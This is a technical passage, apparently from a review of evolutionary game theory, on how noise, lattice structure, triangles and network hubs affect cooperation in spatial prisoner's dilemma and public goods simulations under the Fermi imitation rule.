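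Even the weak-selection calculation takes a lot of computation on a large irregular graph. It needs a coalescence time for each pair of players, so it involves solving 4,950 linear equations for 100 players and 499,500 for 1,000. With standard methods, the solving time grows as the sixth power of the number of players, N, so doubling the population makes the calculation take 64 times as long. For games played in groups, the number of equations grows as N to the power L + 1, where L is the size of the largest group. Wang and colleagues report that a calculation for about 1,000 players exceeds the memory of a personal laptop and that the largest published one has about 5,000, whereas the same laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000.

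## Simulations on the square lattice

Nobody has solved the Fermi rule exactly for a large lattice at low or moderate temperature, so most of the evidence comes from simulation. Researchers have mainly simulated a square lattice with four neighbours per player, using Nowak and May's payoffs, R = 1 and P = S = 0.

### How a simulation finds the threshold

The players fill a grid of L by L sites whose opposite edges join up, so that everyone has four neighbours. Each player starts as a cooperator or a defector at random, then revises their strategy by the one-at-a-time procedure described earlier. On a large lattice, the average level of cooperation after the population settles does not depend on the initial share of cooperators. Under Nowak and May's simultaneous updating it often does, because small groups of defectors can stay forever where the random start put them. When players revise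 one at a time, these groups wander, collide and disappear.

The critical temptation T_c is harder to measure than the steady level. One can raise T in small steps until the cooperators die out, but in a single run the last few may vanish by chance. Close to T_c, regions also influence each other over longer distances, and the population takes longer to settle. Going ten times closer to T_c makes this distance about 5 times longer and the settling time about 20 times longer. Larger lattices reduce the problem. Szabó and Tőke used lattices from L = 200 to L = 1,000, and later simulations reached L = 2,000, or four million players.

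Researchers usually estimate the threshold temperature T_c by fitting simulation data. Near the threshold, the frequency of cooperators is roughly proportional to (T_c − T) raised to some power. They plot the logarithm of the frequency against the logarithm of T_c − T and choose the T_c that gives the straightest line. The slope of that line is the power, or critical exponent. Physicists write it as β, which is also a common symbol for the unrelated selection intensity, so the text below calls it only "the exponent".

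### The 1998 thresholds

Szabó and Tőke's model includes self-play. At K = 0.5, everyone ends up cooperating if T is below 1.2687 and defecting if T is above 1.6644, while cooperators and defectors coexist in between. At K = 0.1, the upper threshold is 1.8472.

At the lower temperature, the frequency of cooperators falls in steps as the temptation payoff T rises, with drops near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2. Two neighbouring defectors surrounded by cooperators earn 3T each, while a cooperator next to one of them earns 4, including the point from self-play. Below T = 4/3 the cooperator earns more, and one of the two defectors soon switches back to cooperation. The drop near T = 3/2 occurs because a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, while a cooperator with two earns 3. At higher temperatures, imitation depends less sharply on these payoff differences, which smooths the steps.

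Self-play turns the model into a snowdrift game when T is above 1.25. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n + 1 in total, the same as it would earn without self-play if R were 1.25 and S were 0.25. In a snowdrift game, cooperators survive even without a network. With four random partners instead of fixed neighbours, their stable share would be 0.25/(T − 1), or 38 per cent at T = 1.6644. On the lattice at K = 0.5, they die out just above T = 1.6644. The 1998 simulations show cooperation lasting at high temptation, but they are poor evidence that the lattice sustains it.

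### Directed percolation

Just below the upper threshold, the few remaining cooperators form scattered colonies that drift and change shape. Colonies sometimes split, merge or vanish. Near the lower threshold, small groups of defectors drift among cooperators. When a neighbour copies a lone defector, the two lower each other's payoffs, and one of them soon switches to cooperation. If the original defector switches, the group has moved by one site.

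An epidemic behaves in much the same way. In the contact process, a standard model of disease on a lattice, an infected site can infect its neighbours and recovers at a fixed rate. An infection that has died out everywhere cannot return, so the infection-free lattice is an absorbing state. As the infection rate drops towards the threshold for survival, the infected share of sites falls to zero as a power of the distance from the threshold, with an exponent of about 0.58 in two dimensions. Many models that differ in their details share this exponent, and physicists call this group directed percolation. Janssen and Grassberger conjectured around 1981 that the group includes every model with short-range interactions, a single quantity that vanishes, a single absorbing state and no special symmetry or conservation law.

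The Fermi rule has two absorbing states, but the population can reach only one of them at each threshold. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, explain why the second state, full cooperation, does not matter at the threshold where cooperators die out. If T is above 1, a few defectors can invade a population of cooperators, so full cooperation is unstable. The payoffs are also asymmetric between the two strategies, which rules out the behaviour of the voter model, where swapping the strategies changes nothing.

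Szabó and Tőke's fits agree with the conjecture, though not very precisely. They give exponents of 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5 for the upper threshold, and 0.62 ± 0.05 at K = 0.5 for the lower one. At K = 0.1 they found no clear power law near the lower threshold, which they attribute to the steps, where the rates at which gangs move, split and disappear change abruptly with T. Hauert and Szabó found an exponent of 0.57 ± 0.03 for the donation game at K = 0.1.

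Villegas and Meloni ran the best recent test of the directed percolation conjecture. They used the Fermi rule at K = 1 on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 players, fixed T at 1.1, and varied S until cooperators barely survived, at S = 0.03754. They then ran the model about 460 million times, starting each run with a single cooperator among defectors. The chance that any cooperators remained after t steps fell as t to the power −0.44, and the average number of cooperators rose as t to the power 0.22, compared with −0.45 and 0.23 for directed percolation. A positive S makes this a snowdrift game, but the conjecture covers that game as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

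With an exponent of 0.58, cooperation falls steeply near T_c. Halving the distance to T_c lowers the frequency of cooperators by only a third, while reducing the distance to a hundredth leaves 7 per cent of the original frequency. The exponent is the same at every finite temperature K above zero, but T_c changes with K.

### An optimum temperature

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured how T_c changes with K without self-play and with S infinitesimally below zero. T_c was highest at about K = 0.32. It falls towards 1 as K goes to zero or to infinity, so in either limit any T above 1 eliminates cooperation.

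Raising the temperature K at a fixed temptation to defect T can first allow cooperators to survive and then eliminate them. At T = 1.03, everyone defects if K is below 0.084 or above 1.15. Between these values the two strategies coexist, and the frequency of cooperators rises to a maximum and then falls as K increases. Both transitions belong to the directed percolation universality class.

Zhang, Sun and Wang (2013), in *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas*, simulated players on a 100 by 100 lattice, mainly to study noisy payoffs. Without payoff noise, at T = 1.06, cooperation also increased with K up to about 0.3 and decreased beyond it.

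Even the best temperature helps cooperators only a little. At K = 0.4, near the peak, T_c is 1.073, so cooperators die out once a defector earns about 7 per cent more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. The donation game is harder on cooperators, because they also lose c whenever they meet a defector. Hauert and Szabó put the threshold at c/(b − c) = 0.0211 for K = 0.1, with payoffs scaled so that R = 1, which means cooperators survive only if the benefit is more than about 48 times the cost.

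### Why some noise helps

Suppose cooperators fill the lower half of the lattice and defectors the upper half. Each cooperator on the straight boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector facing her has one cooperating neighbour and earns T. At low temperature, the defector will almost certainly copy this cooperator if he selects her for comparison, so the boundary appears to favour cooperation.

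As in the earlier example of a straight border, a defector who copies a cooperator then earns only 1, while the defectors on either side earn 2T, so the new cooperator usually returns to defection.

Sometimes two cooperators advance with one defector between them before either switches back. In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, Szabó, Antal and colleagues (2000) identified this as the configuration that destroys cooperation at zero temperature. The defector in the middle has cooperators on three sides and earns 3T. The boundary cooperator behind the defector earns only 3, so she switches to defection and breaks the row. The cooperator at the broken end of a row earns 2, while the defector next to her earns 2T, so she defects too, and then the next one does. Defection spreads through the whole row this way for any T above 1. When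 simulated players copied only neighbours who earned more, a random mix of cooperators and defectors always ended in full defection, in one, two and three dimensions.

The effect of temperature depends on the payoff differences between neighbouring cooperators and defectors, which are large when the cooperator is ahead and small when she is behind. On the straight boundary she is ahead by 3 − T, which is close to 2. She is behind by 2(T − 1) at the end of a broken row, and by 3(T − 1) against the defector with cooperators on three sides. For T = 1.05 these deficits are only 0.10 and 0.15. The table gives the probability that the defector in each pair copies the cooperator if he draws her. The probability that she copies him if she draws him is one minus that number.

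| Where the two players meet | She earns | He earns | K = 0.02 | K = 0.3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | 3 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| End of a broken row | 2 | 2.10 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| He has cooperators on three sides | 3 | 3.15 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| She has just advanced, he is beside her | 1 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

At K = 0.02, small payoff deficits are as decisive as large ones, so broken rows of cooperators shrink. At K = 0.3, a broken row is almost as likely to grow as to shrink, while cooperators on a straight boundary still win nearly every time. The noise does little to help a cooperator who has just advanced alone, because her payoff is too far below that of the neighbouring defectors. At K = 10, even the large payoff advantage on a straight boundary has almost no effect, so cooperators lose their main source of growth.

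This reasoning explains why the best temperature lies between the small deficits and the large advantage, but it does not give the value 0.32, which depends on how often each configuration occurs. *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2009) offers a similar explanation, in which moderate noise lets cooperators spread while making the defectors with the highest payoffs less likely to be copied. It also reports an optimal noise level under two variants of the copying rule. The kagome lattice also has four neighbours per player, but under the Fermi rule, cooperation there is highest without noise.

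### Temperatures up to 100

The 1998 and 2005 simulations covered a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo (2017), in *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model*, simulated temperatures up to K = 10 without self-play and K = 100 with it. Their lattices were small (L = 100 or 200), but they averaged at least 200 runs per setting and discarded the first 100,000 steps of each run. The table combines their thresholds with the earlier ones.

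| Model | K | Everyone cooperates below T = | Everyone defects above T = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-play | 0.4 | 0.952 | 1.073 |
| Without self-play | 1 | 0.977 | 1.035 |
| Without self-play | 10 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| With self-play | 0.5 | 1.269 | 1.664 |
| With self-play | 1 | 1.311 | 1.631 |
| With self-play | 100 | 1.462 | 1.540 |

The older and newer results are consistent. Without self-play, the upper threshold of 1.035 at K = 1 is what one would expect if cooperators at T = 1.03 survive until K = 1.15. With self-play, the 2017 values continue the trend of the 1998 ones. Santos and colleagues mistakenly describe Szabó and Tőke's model as one without self-play, and a reader who relied on that description would wrongly conclude that the two sets of simulations disagree.

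There is no optimum temperature above zero with self-play, because the upper threshold falls steadily from 2 as K rises from zero. With self-play, two adjacent cooperators among defectors earn 2 each, and every defector next to them earns T, so even a pair can grow at low temperature as long as T is below 2. Without self-play they earn 1 each and soon disappear. The extra point each cooperator earns from self-play therefore determines whether low temperature is best or worst for cooperation.

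At high temperature, the range of T in which the strategies coexist narrows around T = 1 without self-play and around T = 1.5 with it. The high-temperature condition for large regular graphs, R + S > T + P, independently gives the same values, 1 without self-play and 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 with it.

Santos and colleagues conclude that with self-play coexistence persists at high temperature, whereas an earlier schematic diagram shows it disappearing. Their results do not rule out that the range of coexistence is narrowing very slowly to zero, since at K = 100 it is 0.08 wide, a fifth of its width at K = 0.5.

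They also tested for directed percolation at more temperatures than anyone had before. At K = 1 without self-play, the exponents were 0.568 at the lower threshold and 0.587 at the upper one. Above K = 2 the direct fit no longer worked, because the frequency of cooperators changes from nearly one to nearly zero within a tiny range of T. They then measured how the rarer strategy declines over time exactly at the threshold, where directed percolation predicts a power of −0.45. Their values lay between −0.43 and −0.47, and some differed from the prediction by more than the stated errors. This evidence is weaker than that from the larger lattices, but none of it suggests a different kind of transition.

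### How far calculation reproduces the curve

The simplest calculation, the mean-field approximation, replaces each player's lattice neighbors with four random partners. Cooperators then die out for every T above 1, as in any large population without a network. T_c is therefore 1 at every temperature, with no peak.

The next step is the pair approximation, which Hauert and Szabó set out for the Fermi rule in an appendix. Let p_CC be the probability that both ends of a random link cooperate, and p_CD the probability that the first end cooperates and the second defects. The frequency of cooperators is p_C = p_CC + p_CD, and that of defectors is p_D = 1 − p_C. Given a player's strategy, the chance that a particular neighbour cooperates is then

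q_C = p_CC / p_C for a cooperator, and q_D = p_CD / p_D for a defector.

Now take a link between a cooperator and a defector. Each of them has three other neighbours. Let n be the number of cooperators among hers and m the number among his. The approximation consists in treating all six of these neighbours as independent, so that n follows a binomial distribution with three draws and chance q_C, and m one with three draws and chance q_D. She earns n and he earns (m + 1)T. If he draws her, he copies her with probability

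f = 1 / (1 + exp[((m + 1)T − n)/K]),

and if she draws him, she copies him with probability 1 − f.

If he copies her, the population gains one cooperator and m + 1 links between cooperators. If she copies him, it loses one cooperator and n such links. A lattice with four neighbours per player has two links for each player, so the rates of change per Monte Carlo step are

dp_C/dt = p_CD × average of (2f − 1)

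dp_CC/dt = (p_CD / 2) × average of [(m + 1)f − n(1 − f)],

where the averages run over all values of m and n with their binomial probabilities. One follows the two equations on a computer until nothing changes any more, and the final p_C is the estimate of the long-run frequency of cooperation.

Both temperature limits can be worked out by hand when cooperators are rare. A defector next to one cooperator then has no other cooperating neighbours, so m = 0 and he earns T. At very high temperature, f is close to 1/2 and the second equation balances when q_C is 1/3. The cooperator then has one cooperating neighbour on average and earns 1, so T_c is 1, which agrees with the simulations.

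At very low temperature, the defector copies the cooperator whenever n is larger than T. For any T between 1 and 2, this happens if at least two of her other three neighbours cooperate. Once cooperators have formed clusters, the equations settle at a q_C of about 0.6, and at least two of those three neighbours then cooperate 65 per cent of the time. Cooperators therefore spread for every T below 2, so the pair approximation gives a T_c of 2 as K falls to zero, whereas the simulations give 1.

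The error comes from setting m to zero. On a square lattice, a defector next to a colony often touches it on two or three sides and earns 2T or 3T, and these are the defectors who break up the cooperators' rows. The pair approximation leaves them out because it ignores closed loops of neighbours. The error is large even at K = 0.1. In the donation game, Hauert and Szabó found that the pair approximation gives 0.290 instead of 0.0211 for the largest c/(b − c) at which cooperators survive, an overestimate by a factor of almost 14.

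Larger clusters include the lattice's loops, which the pair approximation leaves out. One tracks the probabilities of all patterns in a block of two by two or three by three players, and approximates the probabilities of wider patterns from overlapping blocks. For example, the probability of a three by two block is approximated by multiplying the probabilities of the two overlapping squares it contains and dividing by the probability of the pair they share. The amount of calculation grows quickly with block size, and Szabó and Tőke already had to solve for 20 unknowns with blocks of six players.

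Szabó and colleagues found in 2005 that two-by-two blocks are enough to recover the shape of the curve, with a peak at a finite temperature and T_c = 1 in both limits. Three-by-three blocks come closer to the simulated values, giving a T_c of 1.066 at K = 0.4, compared with 1.073 in simulations. Because two independent methods agree on the shape, the optimum is unlikely to be an artefact of lattice size or running time.

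No finite block gives the right behaviour at the threshold, because the fluctuations there extend over distances larger than any block. At K = 0.4, blocks of two by two predict that cooperation jumps suddenly to zero, and blocks of three by three predict a linear decline. In the simulations, the frequency of cooperation falls to zero as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58.

*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) treats an easier case, a different game on a network where each player has four neighbours and plays in groups of five. In both the equations and simulations with 100,000 players, cooperators survive without noise if the multiplication factor r is above 2.5. As the temperature rises, the required r approaches 5, the group size, as high-temperature theory also predicts. Low temperatures eliminate cooperation in the lattice game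 without self-play, but not in this game.

### Noise in the payoffs

*Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) adds emotions and free will to the mistakes and fluctuating payoffs that K might stand for. Simulations with fluctuating payoffs show that these sources of noise are not all interchangeable.

In 2006 Matjaž Perc kept K very low and instead added a random term to the payoffs. As the size of this term grew, the frequency of cooperators first rose and then fell, much as it does when K increases. Perc and Marhl (2006), in *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game*, compare the effect to coherence resonance, in which a system behaves most regularly at an intermediate level of noise. Stochastic resonance also has a best noise level, but there the noise strengthens the response to an external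 periodic signal, which these games lack.

*Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* (2007) explains the optimum for a game with T = 1 + r, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −r. Defection earns r more than cooperation against either type of opponent, while mutual cooperation earns 1 more than mutual defection. If r is small, moderate noise in the payoffs often reverses the order of T and R or of P and S, but rarely that of R and P. For example, if r is 0.1 and each payoff varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, T falls below R about 41 per cent of the time and R falls below P only about 1 per cent of the time. Stronger noise also reverses the order of R and P, and cooperators lose their advantage. By the same logic, moderate noise in copying cancels the small deficits on the boundary between cooperators and defectors but preserves the large advantage.

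Zhang and colleagues found no such optimum. In their model, each player multiplies her total payoff by 1 + αχ before comparing it, where χ is a random number between −1 and 1, drawn separately for each player. With K = 0.1 and T = 1.10, cooperators died out without this noise, survived when α was above about 0.18, and took over the whole lattice above about 0.64. T_c rose steadily with α. With only 10,000 players on the lattice, chance could shift these values somewhat, but it could hardly produce the trend.

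This is probably because the noise is proportional to the payoff. At α = 0.4, a cooperator on a straight boundary appears to earn between 1.8 and 4.2, and the defector facing her between 0.66 and 1.54, so the cooperator always appears to earn more. But if a cooperator earns 3 and a defector earns 3.3, either can appear to earn more. The noise can therefore reverse small deficits but not the large advantage. As long as α is below 1, a player who earns nothing never appears to earn more than one who earns something, so the noise never reverses the comparison that limits Perc's effect.

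Changing the temperature could not have had the same effect, because without payoff noise T_c peaks only a little above 1.07, and cooperators at T = 1.10 die out at every K. Traulsen and colleagues' suggestion that varying payoffs act roughly like a change of temperature therefore does not hold for this kind of variation on a lattice. *Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect* (Tanimoto, 2016) compares two further sources of noise, mistakes in carrying out an action and a randomly disturbed payoff table. It too attributes the gain in cooperation to randomness where cooperators and defectors meet. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, raising K generally reduced cooperation once the payoffs were noisy, presumably because the payoff noise had already produced the effect that a moderate rise in K would otherwise have.

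## Simulations on other graphs

Even if everyone has four neighbours, the temperature K that best supports cooperation depends on how the players are linked. On the square lattice, cooperators withstand the highest temptation to defect when K is about 0.32. On some other graphs, they do best when K is zero, mainly because those graphs contain triangles, sets of three players who are all neighbours of each other.

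### Graphs with four neighbours per player

Szabó and colleagues also simulated two lattices with triangles in the 2005 study where they found the square-lattice peak. In the kagome lattice, triangles touch only at their corners and each player belongs to two of them. The other lattice consists of groups of four players who are all linked to one another, and each player has one more link to a player in a nearby group. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki added two random graphs in *Cooperation in noisy case*. One joins players at random, so a large population has almost no triangles or other short loops. In the other, triangles touch at their corners, as in the kagome lattice, but are joined at random. The game is the same as before, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and no self-play.

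| Graph | Triangles | T_c as K approaches zero | As K rises, T_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | none | 1 | peaks near K = 0.32 |
| Random graph | almost none | 1 | peaks near K = 0.37 |
| Lattice of four-player groups | only inside the groups | 1 | behaves almost as on the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | connected throughout | 3/2 | falls steadily |
| Random graph of triangles | connected throughout | about 3/2 | falls steadily |

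At very high temperature K, T_c approaches 1 on all five graphs. The random graph of triangles has the highest T_c at low K, but above about K = 0.4 the random graph without triangles has a higher T_c. Vukov and colleagues had to simulate up to four million players, partly because the few short loops in a smaller random graph noticeably affect the result at low K.

Near T_c, the frequency of cooperators on the triangle-free random graph is proportional to T_c − T, so it falls less abruptly than on the square lattice, where it is proportional to (T_c − T)^0.58.

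### Why triangles help at low temperature

Suppose three cooperators form a triangle in a kagome lattice otherwise full of defectors. Each cooperator earns 2 from the other two. Each also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members are defectors who each earn T from her alone. At low temperature, cooperation then spreads in the following steps.

1. One of these two defectors compares himself with the cooperator and copies her, because 2 is more than T.
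2. The new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. She will soon return to defection if nothing else changes.
3. The original cooperator now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The remaining defector in the second triangle has two and earns 2T.
4. If T is below 3/2, he copies the original cooperator when he draws her. The second triangle then consists of three cooperators, and the process can start again from its two new members.

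Vukov and colleagues call the fourth step very probable. At zero temperature, it has a one-in-four chance per attempt, because three of the new cooperator's four neighbours are defectors with higher payoffs than hers, while the remaining defector has only one neighbour with a higher payoff than his. That chance is enough because a failed attempt leaves the original three cooperators unchanged. If T is above 3/2, the remaining defector has a higher payoff than the original cooperator, who may then copy him and break up the triangle.

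A block of four cooperators on the square lattice is less safe than a triangle of cooperators, although each member earns 2 in both. Two neighbouring defectors beside the block face different cooperators. When one defector switches to cooperation, the other earns 2T, while the cooperator facing him still earns 2. The remaining defector has no reason to copy that cooperator, and she may copy him. In a triangle, both defectors face the same cooperator, whose payoff rises when the first defector switches.

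On a graph without loops, any finite group of cooperators has end members with only one cooperating neighbour. They earn 1, while every defector next to them earns at least T. At zero temperature no defector copies an end member, so the group cannot grow outwards and eventually disappears. Noise makes such small deficits matter less, as on the square lattice. With T = 1.05 and K = 0.37, a defector who earns T copies an end member with probability 0.47 if he picks her for comparison, so the group can grow. On graphs with connected triangles, cooperators do not need noise to spread, and noise mainly breaks up their triangles. At T = 1.2 and K = 0.3, for example, a cooperator who earns 2 copies a defector who earns T about 6 per cent of the time.

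Longer loops hinder the spread of cooperation on both kinds of graph. As cooperation spreads through the kagome lattice, two of its branches often meet at the same defector. With one cooperator on each side, the defector earns 2T while each of those cooperators earns only 2, so it blocks both branches. In a large random graph of triangles, the branches of a single growing group almost never meet again, which is why T_c is higher there than on the kagome lattice. A random start still produces many separate groups that block each other. The frequency of cooperation then settles at the level where spreading and blocking balance.

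The same steps apply to the donation game. In both comparisons, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, so she earns more if b exceeds 4c. This threshold is far lower than the one on the square lattice at K = 0.1, where cooperators need a b of about 48c.

Ignoring loops cannot be the only reason the pair approximation fails at low temperature, because it also fails on the triangle-free random graph, which has almost no loops. Vukov and colleagues tracked clusters of five and eight players and still got the wrong result near K = 0. The calculation showed cooperation disappearing only when they used clusters of 11.

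### Testing the triangle conjecture

Szabó and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that cooperators survive as K approaches zero if overlapping triangles connect the whole graph. The groups of four show why triangles alone are not enough. Their clustering coefficient, the chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, is 1/2, higher than the 1/3 on the kagome lattice. But a defector who copies a cooperator from another group earns only 1, less than the defectors in his own group earn from him, so cooperation does not spread easily between groups.

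Preliminary simulations on other lattices mostly agreed with the conjecture. Low temperature was best for cooperation on the triangular lattice and on a square lattice with eight neighbours, while cooperators died out near K = 0 on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. Szabó and colleagues also list the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours among the graphs with connected triangles, but this lattice has no triangles if those are the eight nearest neighbours. Either the simulation used other links, or cooperators can survive at low temperature without triangles.

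The conjecture excludes one-dimensional graphs. If players stand in a line and each is linked to the two nearest players on each side, triangles connect the whole population, yet cooperators and defectors do not coexist, and the population jumps from full cooperation to full defection as T rises. Very large groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else are another problem, because the population inside them behaves as it would without a network.

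*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) provides a later test at K = 0.001 with a different game, and its results fit the conjecture. Each player collects a payoff only from the group made up of herself and her neighbours, which is equivalent to a donation game with self-play. When r, the factor that multiplies contributions, was between half the group size and the full group size, cooperators and defectors coexisted on the kagome, triangular and eight-neighbour square lattices, but cooperators died out on the four-neighbour square lattice.

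Some cooperators survived on the honeycomb lattice even though it has no triangles, so it fits less well. These cooperators were the remains of clusters in the random starting state that could neither grow nor shrink. Because self-play can change which temperature is best, this result is not a direct counterexample to a conjecture about the game without self-play.

### Other games and other update rules

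The results so far concern games with S = 0. Roca and colleagues simulated a wider range of games, with R = 1, P = 0, S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2. This range includes the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. They compared lattices of 10,000 players with random graphs in which every player has the same number of neighbours, under five update rules including the Fermi rule.

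On average over this range of prisoner's dilemmas, lattices barely increased cooperation except under Nowak and May's rule, in which players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. In the stag hunt, lattices with many triangles increased cooperation under every rule, though by different amounts. They usually reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game, except under Nowak and May's rule.

These findings are compatible with a T_c of 3/2 on the kagome lattice. If S is not zero, a cooperator in a triangle earns 2 + 2S before the first defector switches and 3 + S afterwards. Cooperation can spread at zero temperature only if the first payoff exceeds T and the second exceeds 2T. Both conditions hold in only a sixth of the prisoner's dilemmas that Roca and colleagues considered. Studies with S = 0 are at the edge of the range, where cooperation is easiest.

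Hauert had concluded from an earlier comparison that lattices help cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas almost regardless of the update rule. Roca and colleagues point out that those simulations ran about 2,600 players for only 48 steps, when a population of that size needs well over 1,000 steps to settle. Updating everyone at once instead of one at a time made little difference under most rules. Randomly rewiring a few links of the lattice also made little difference, as long as most triangles remained.

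Triangles matter in these games because a player who copies a cooperator is also linked to some of that cooperator's partners, many of whom cooperate. The share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours is therefore higher than in the whole population. In a stag hunt, this can lift a local group above the tipping point when the population as a whole is below it. In a snowdrift game, clustered cooperators raise the payoffs of neighbouring defectors, so defection spreads until cooperation is less frequent than it would be without a network. The square lattice, which has four neighbours per player and no triangles, gave much the same results as a random graph.

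For the Fermi rule, Roca and colleagues used a lattice with eight neighbours and β = 10, 1 and 0.1. At β = 10 the results resembled those for proportional imitation. As β fell, the lattice had less effect, and the effect became symmetric between the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. An approximation by Ohtsuki and Nowak for random graphs at high temperature has the same symmetry. It treats the graph as a change in the payoffs that adds

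Δ = (S − T + 1)/(k − 2)

to S and subtracts it from T, where k is the number of neighbours. With k = 8, S = 0.7 and T = 1.3, this raises cooperation in the snowdrift game from 70 to 77 per cent. With S = 0.3 and T = 1.7, it lowers it from 30 to 23 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma Δ is negative, so defection still wins.

The number of neighbours also changes the effect of temperature. In *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, Sakamoto and Ueda (2024) simulated random graphs with 3 to 24 neighbours per player. They used payoffs of R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r is the cost of cooperating, and averaged each player's payoff per game. With four neighbours, the highest r at which cooperators survived rose until the temperature reached about 0.05 (equivalent to K = 0.2 with summed payoffs), then fell. Increasing the number of neighbours from three to six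 let cooperators survive at a higher r, but from 10 to 24 the range of coexistence narrowed, as one would expect when a graph comes closer to linking everyone.

Their maps also show intermediate frequencies of cooperation at temperatures above 1, but the strategies do not necessarily coexist there. At a temperature of 100, some runs ended in full cooperation and others in full defection, so averaging over them gives an intermediate frequency.

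### Networks with hubs

Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 4,000 players who had eight neighbours on average. Scale-free networks have a few hubs, or players with far more neighbours than the rest, and hardly any triangles. The other kind imitates real social networks, with smaller hubs, many triangles and visible communities. Players summed their payoffs and used the Fermi rule with β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 (K = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100). Average cooperation tended to fall as K rose, and was slightly lower on the model social networks than in earlier simulations on scale-free ones. The type of network made little difference to cooperation when copying was almost random.

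The effect of a given K varies across such a network. Suppose T is just above 1. A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 25. A defector with two neighbours, of whom only the hub cooperates, earns about 1, which is 24 points less. The payoffs of two players with two neighbours each usually differ by only about 1 point. The table gives the chance that the lower-earning player copies the other.

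| Comparison | Difference | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two players with two neighbours each | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Between one of them and the hub | 24 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

At K = 10, players with few neighbours copy one another almost at random, but they nearly always copy the hub if they draw it. The hub copies one of them only 8 per cent of the time. Dividing K by the number of games each player plays gives a noise of 0.2 per game for the hub and 5 for a player with two neighbours. The same K therefore has little effect on imitation around the hub and a large effect elsewhere, which may be why cooperation on these networks persists under moderate noise.

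If players average their payoffs, the hub in the example and the defector both earn 0.5, so the hub loses its advantage. Averaging does more than rescale the temperature, because it also makes a hub's payoff depend less on each neighbour. One neighbour's switch changes the hub's payoff by 1/50, compared with 1/2 for a player with two neighbours.

Antonioni and Tomassini measured how averaging payoffs instead of summing them affects cooperation under proportional imitation. With summed payoffs, cooperation averaged about 14 per cent over all the prisoner's dilemmas they tried, on both kinds of network. With averaged payoffs it almost vanished, and the results resembled those for random graphs where everyone has the same number of neighbours. When they mixed the two, cooperation fell as the weight on the average rose. They suspect that real situations lie in between, because keeping up many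 relationships takes effort and people with many contacts meet each of them less often. In high-temperature theory, too, hubs can help cooperation under the Fermi rule only if payoffs are summed.

The review *Evolutionary game theory* concludes that population structure has no general effect on cooperation, and that even for one type of network the effect depends on the game and the update rule. On networks with hubs, it also depends on how players combine their payoffs.

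### Public goods games

In a spatial public goods game, each player belongs to a group centred on herself and to one centred on each of her neighbours, which gives five groups of five on the square lattice. Players who are not neighbours can therefore affect each other's payoffs. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, tested whether this changes the best temperature by comparing these games with games in pairs and measuring the lowest r at which cooperators survive.

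When players interacted in pairs on the square lattice, this r was lowest at an intermediate K. In groups of five, it fell steadily as K approached zero. Switching from pairs to groups had the same effect on the honeycomb lattice, with groups of four, and on a random graph, with groups of five. On the triangular lattice, which already has connected triangles, r was lowest at low K both in pairs and in groups of seven.

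Their explanation is that sharing a group links players indirectly, which creates triangles that the graph does not have. Flores and colleagues quantify this by counting how many times each contribution enters a player's payoff. On the square lattice, a player's payoff includes their own contribution five times and that of each direct or diagonal neighbour twice. Diagonal neighbours therefore affect a player's payoff as much as direct neighbours do, although the player can copy only direct neighbours.

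Their simulations at K = 0.001 support this explanation. On the square lattice, cooperators died out when players collected payoffs only from their own group. When they collected payoffs from all five groups, 54 per cent cooperated at an r of 0.8 times the group size.

The graph still affects how often players cooperate. On the kagome lattice, only 22 per cent of players cooperated, even though it has more triangles than the square lattice. The starting state also matters. When only 10 per cent of players cooperated at first, cooperation could survive on the kagome lattice but not on the square lattice, where it needs larger initial clusters.

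Low temperature does not always give the most cooperation, even on the square lattice. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, gave players different abilities to pass on their strategies. As noise rose, the frequency of cooperators could rise, fall, peak or dip, depending on r, on whether players differed in this ability, and on whether they all revised their strategies at once. This is compatible with the results of Szolnoki and colleagues, who measured the r needed for any cooperators to survive. At a higher r, where cooperators survive anyway, their frequency can respond to noise differently.

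### When players copy each other's temperature

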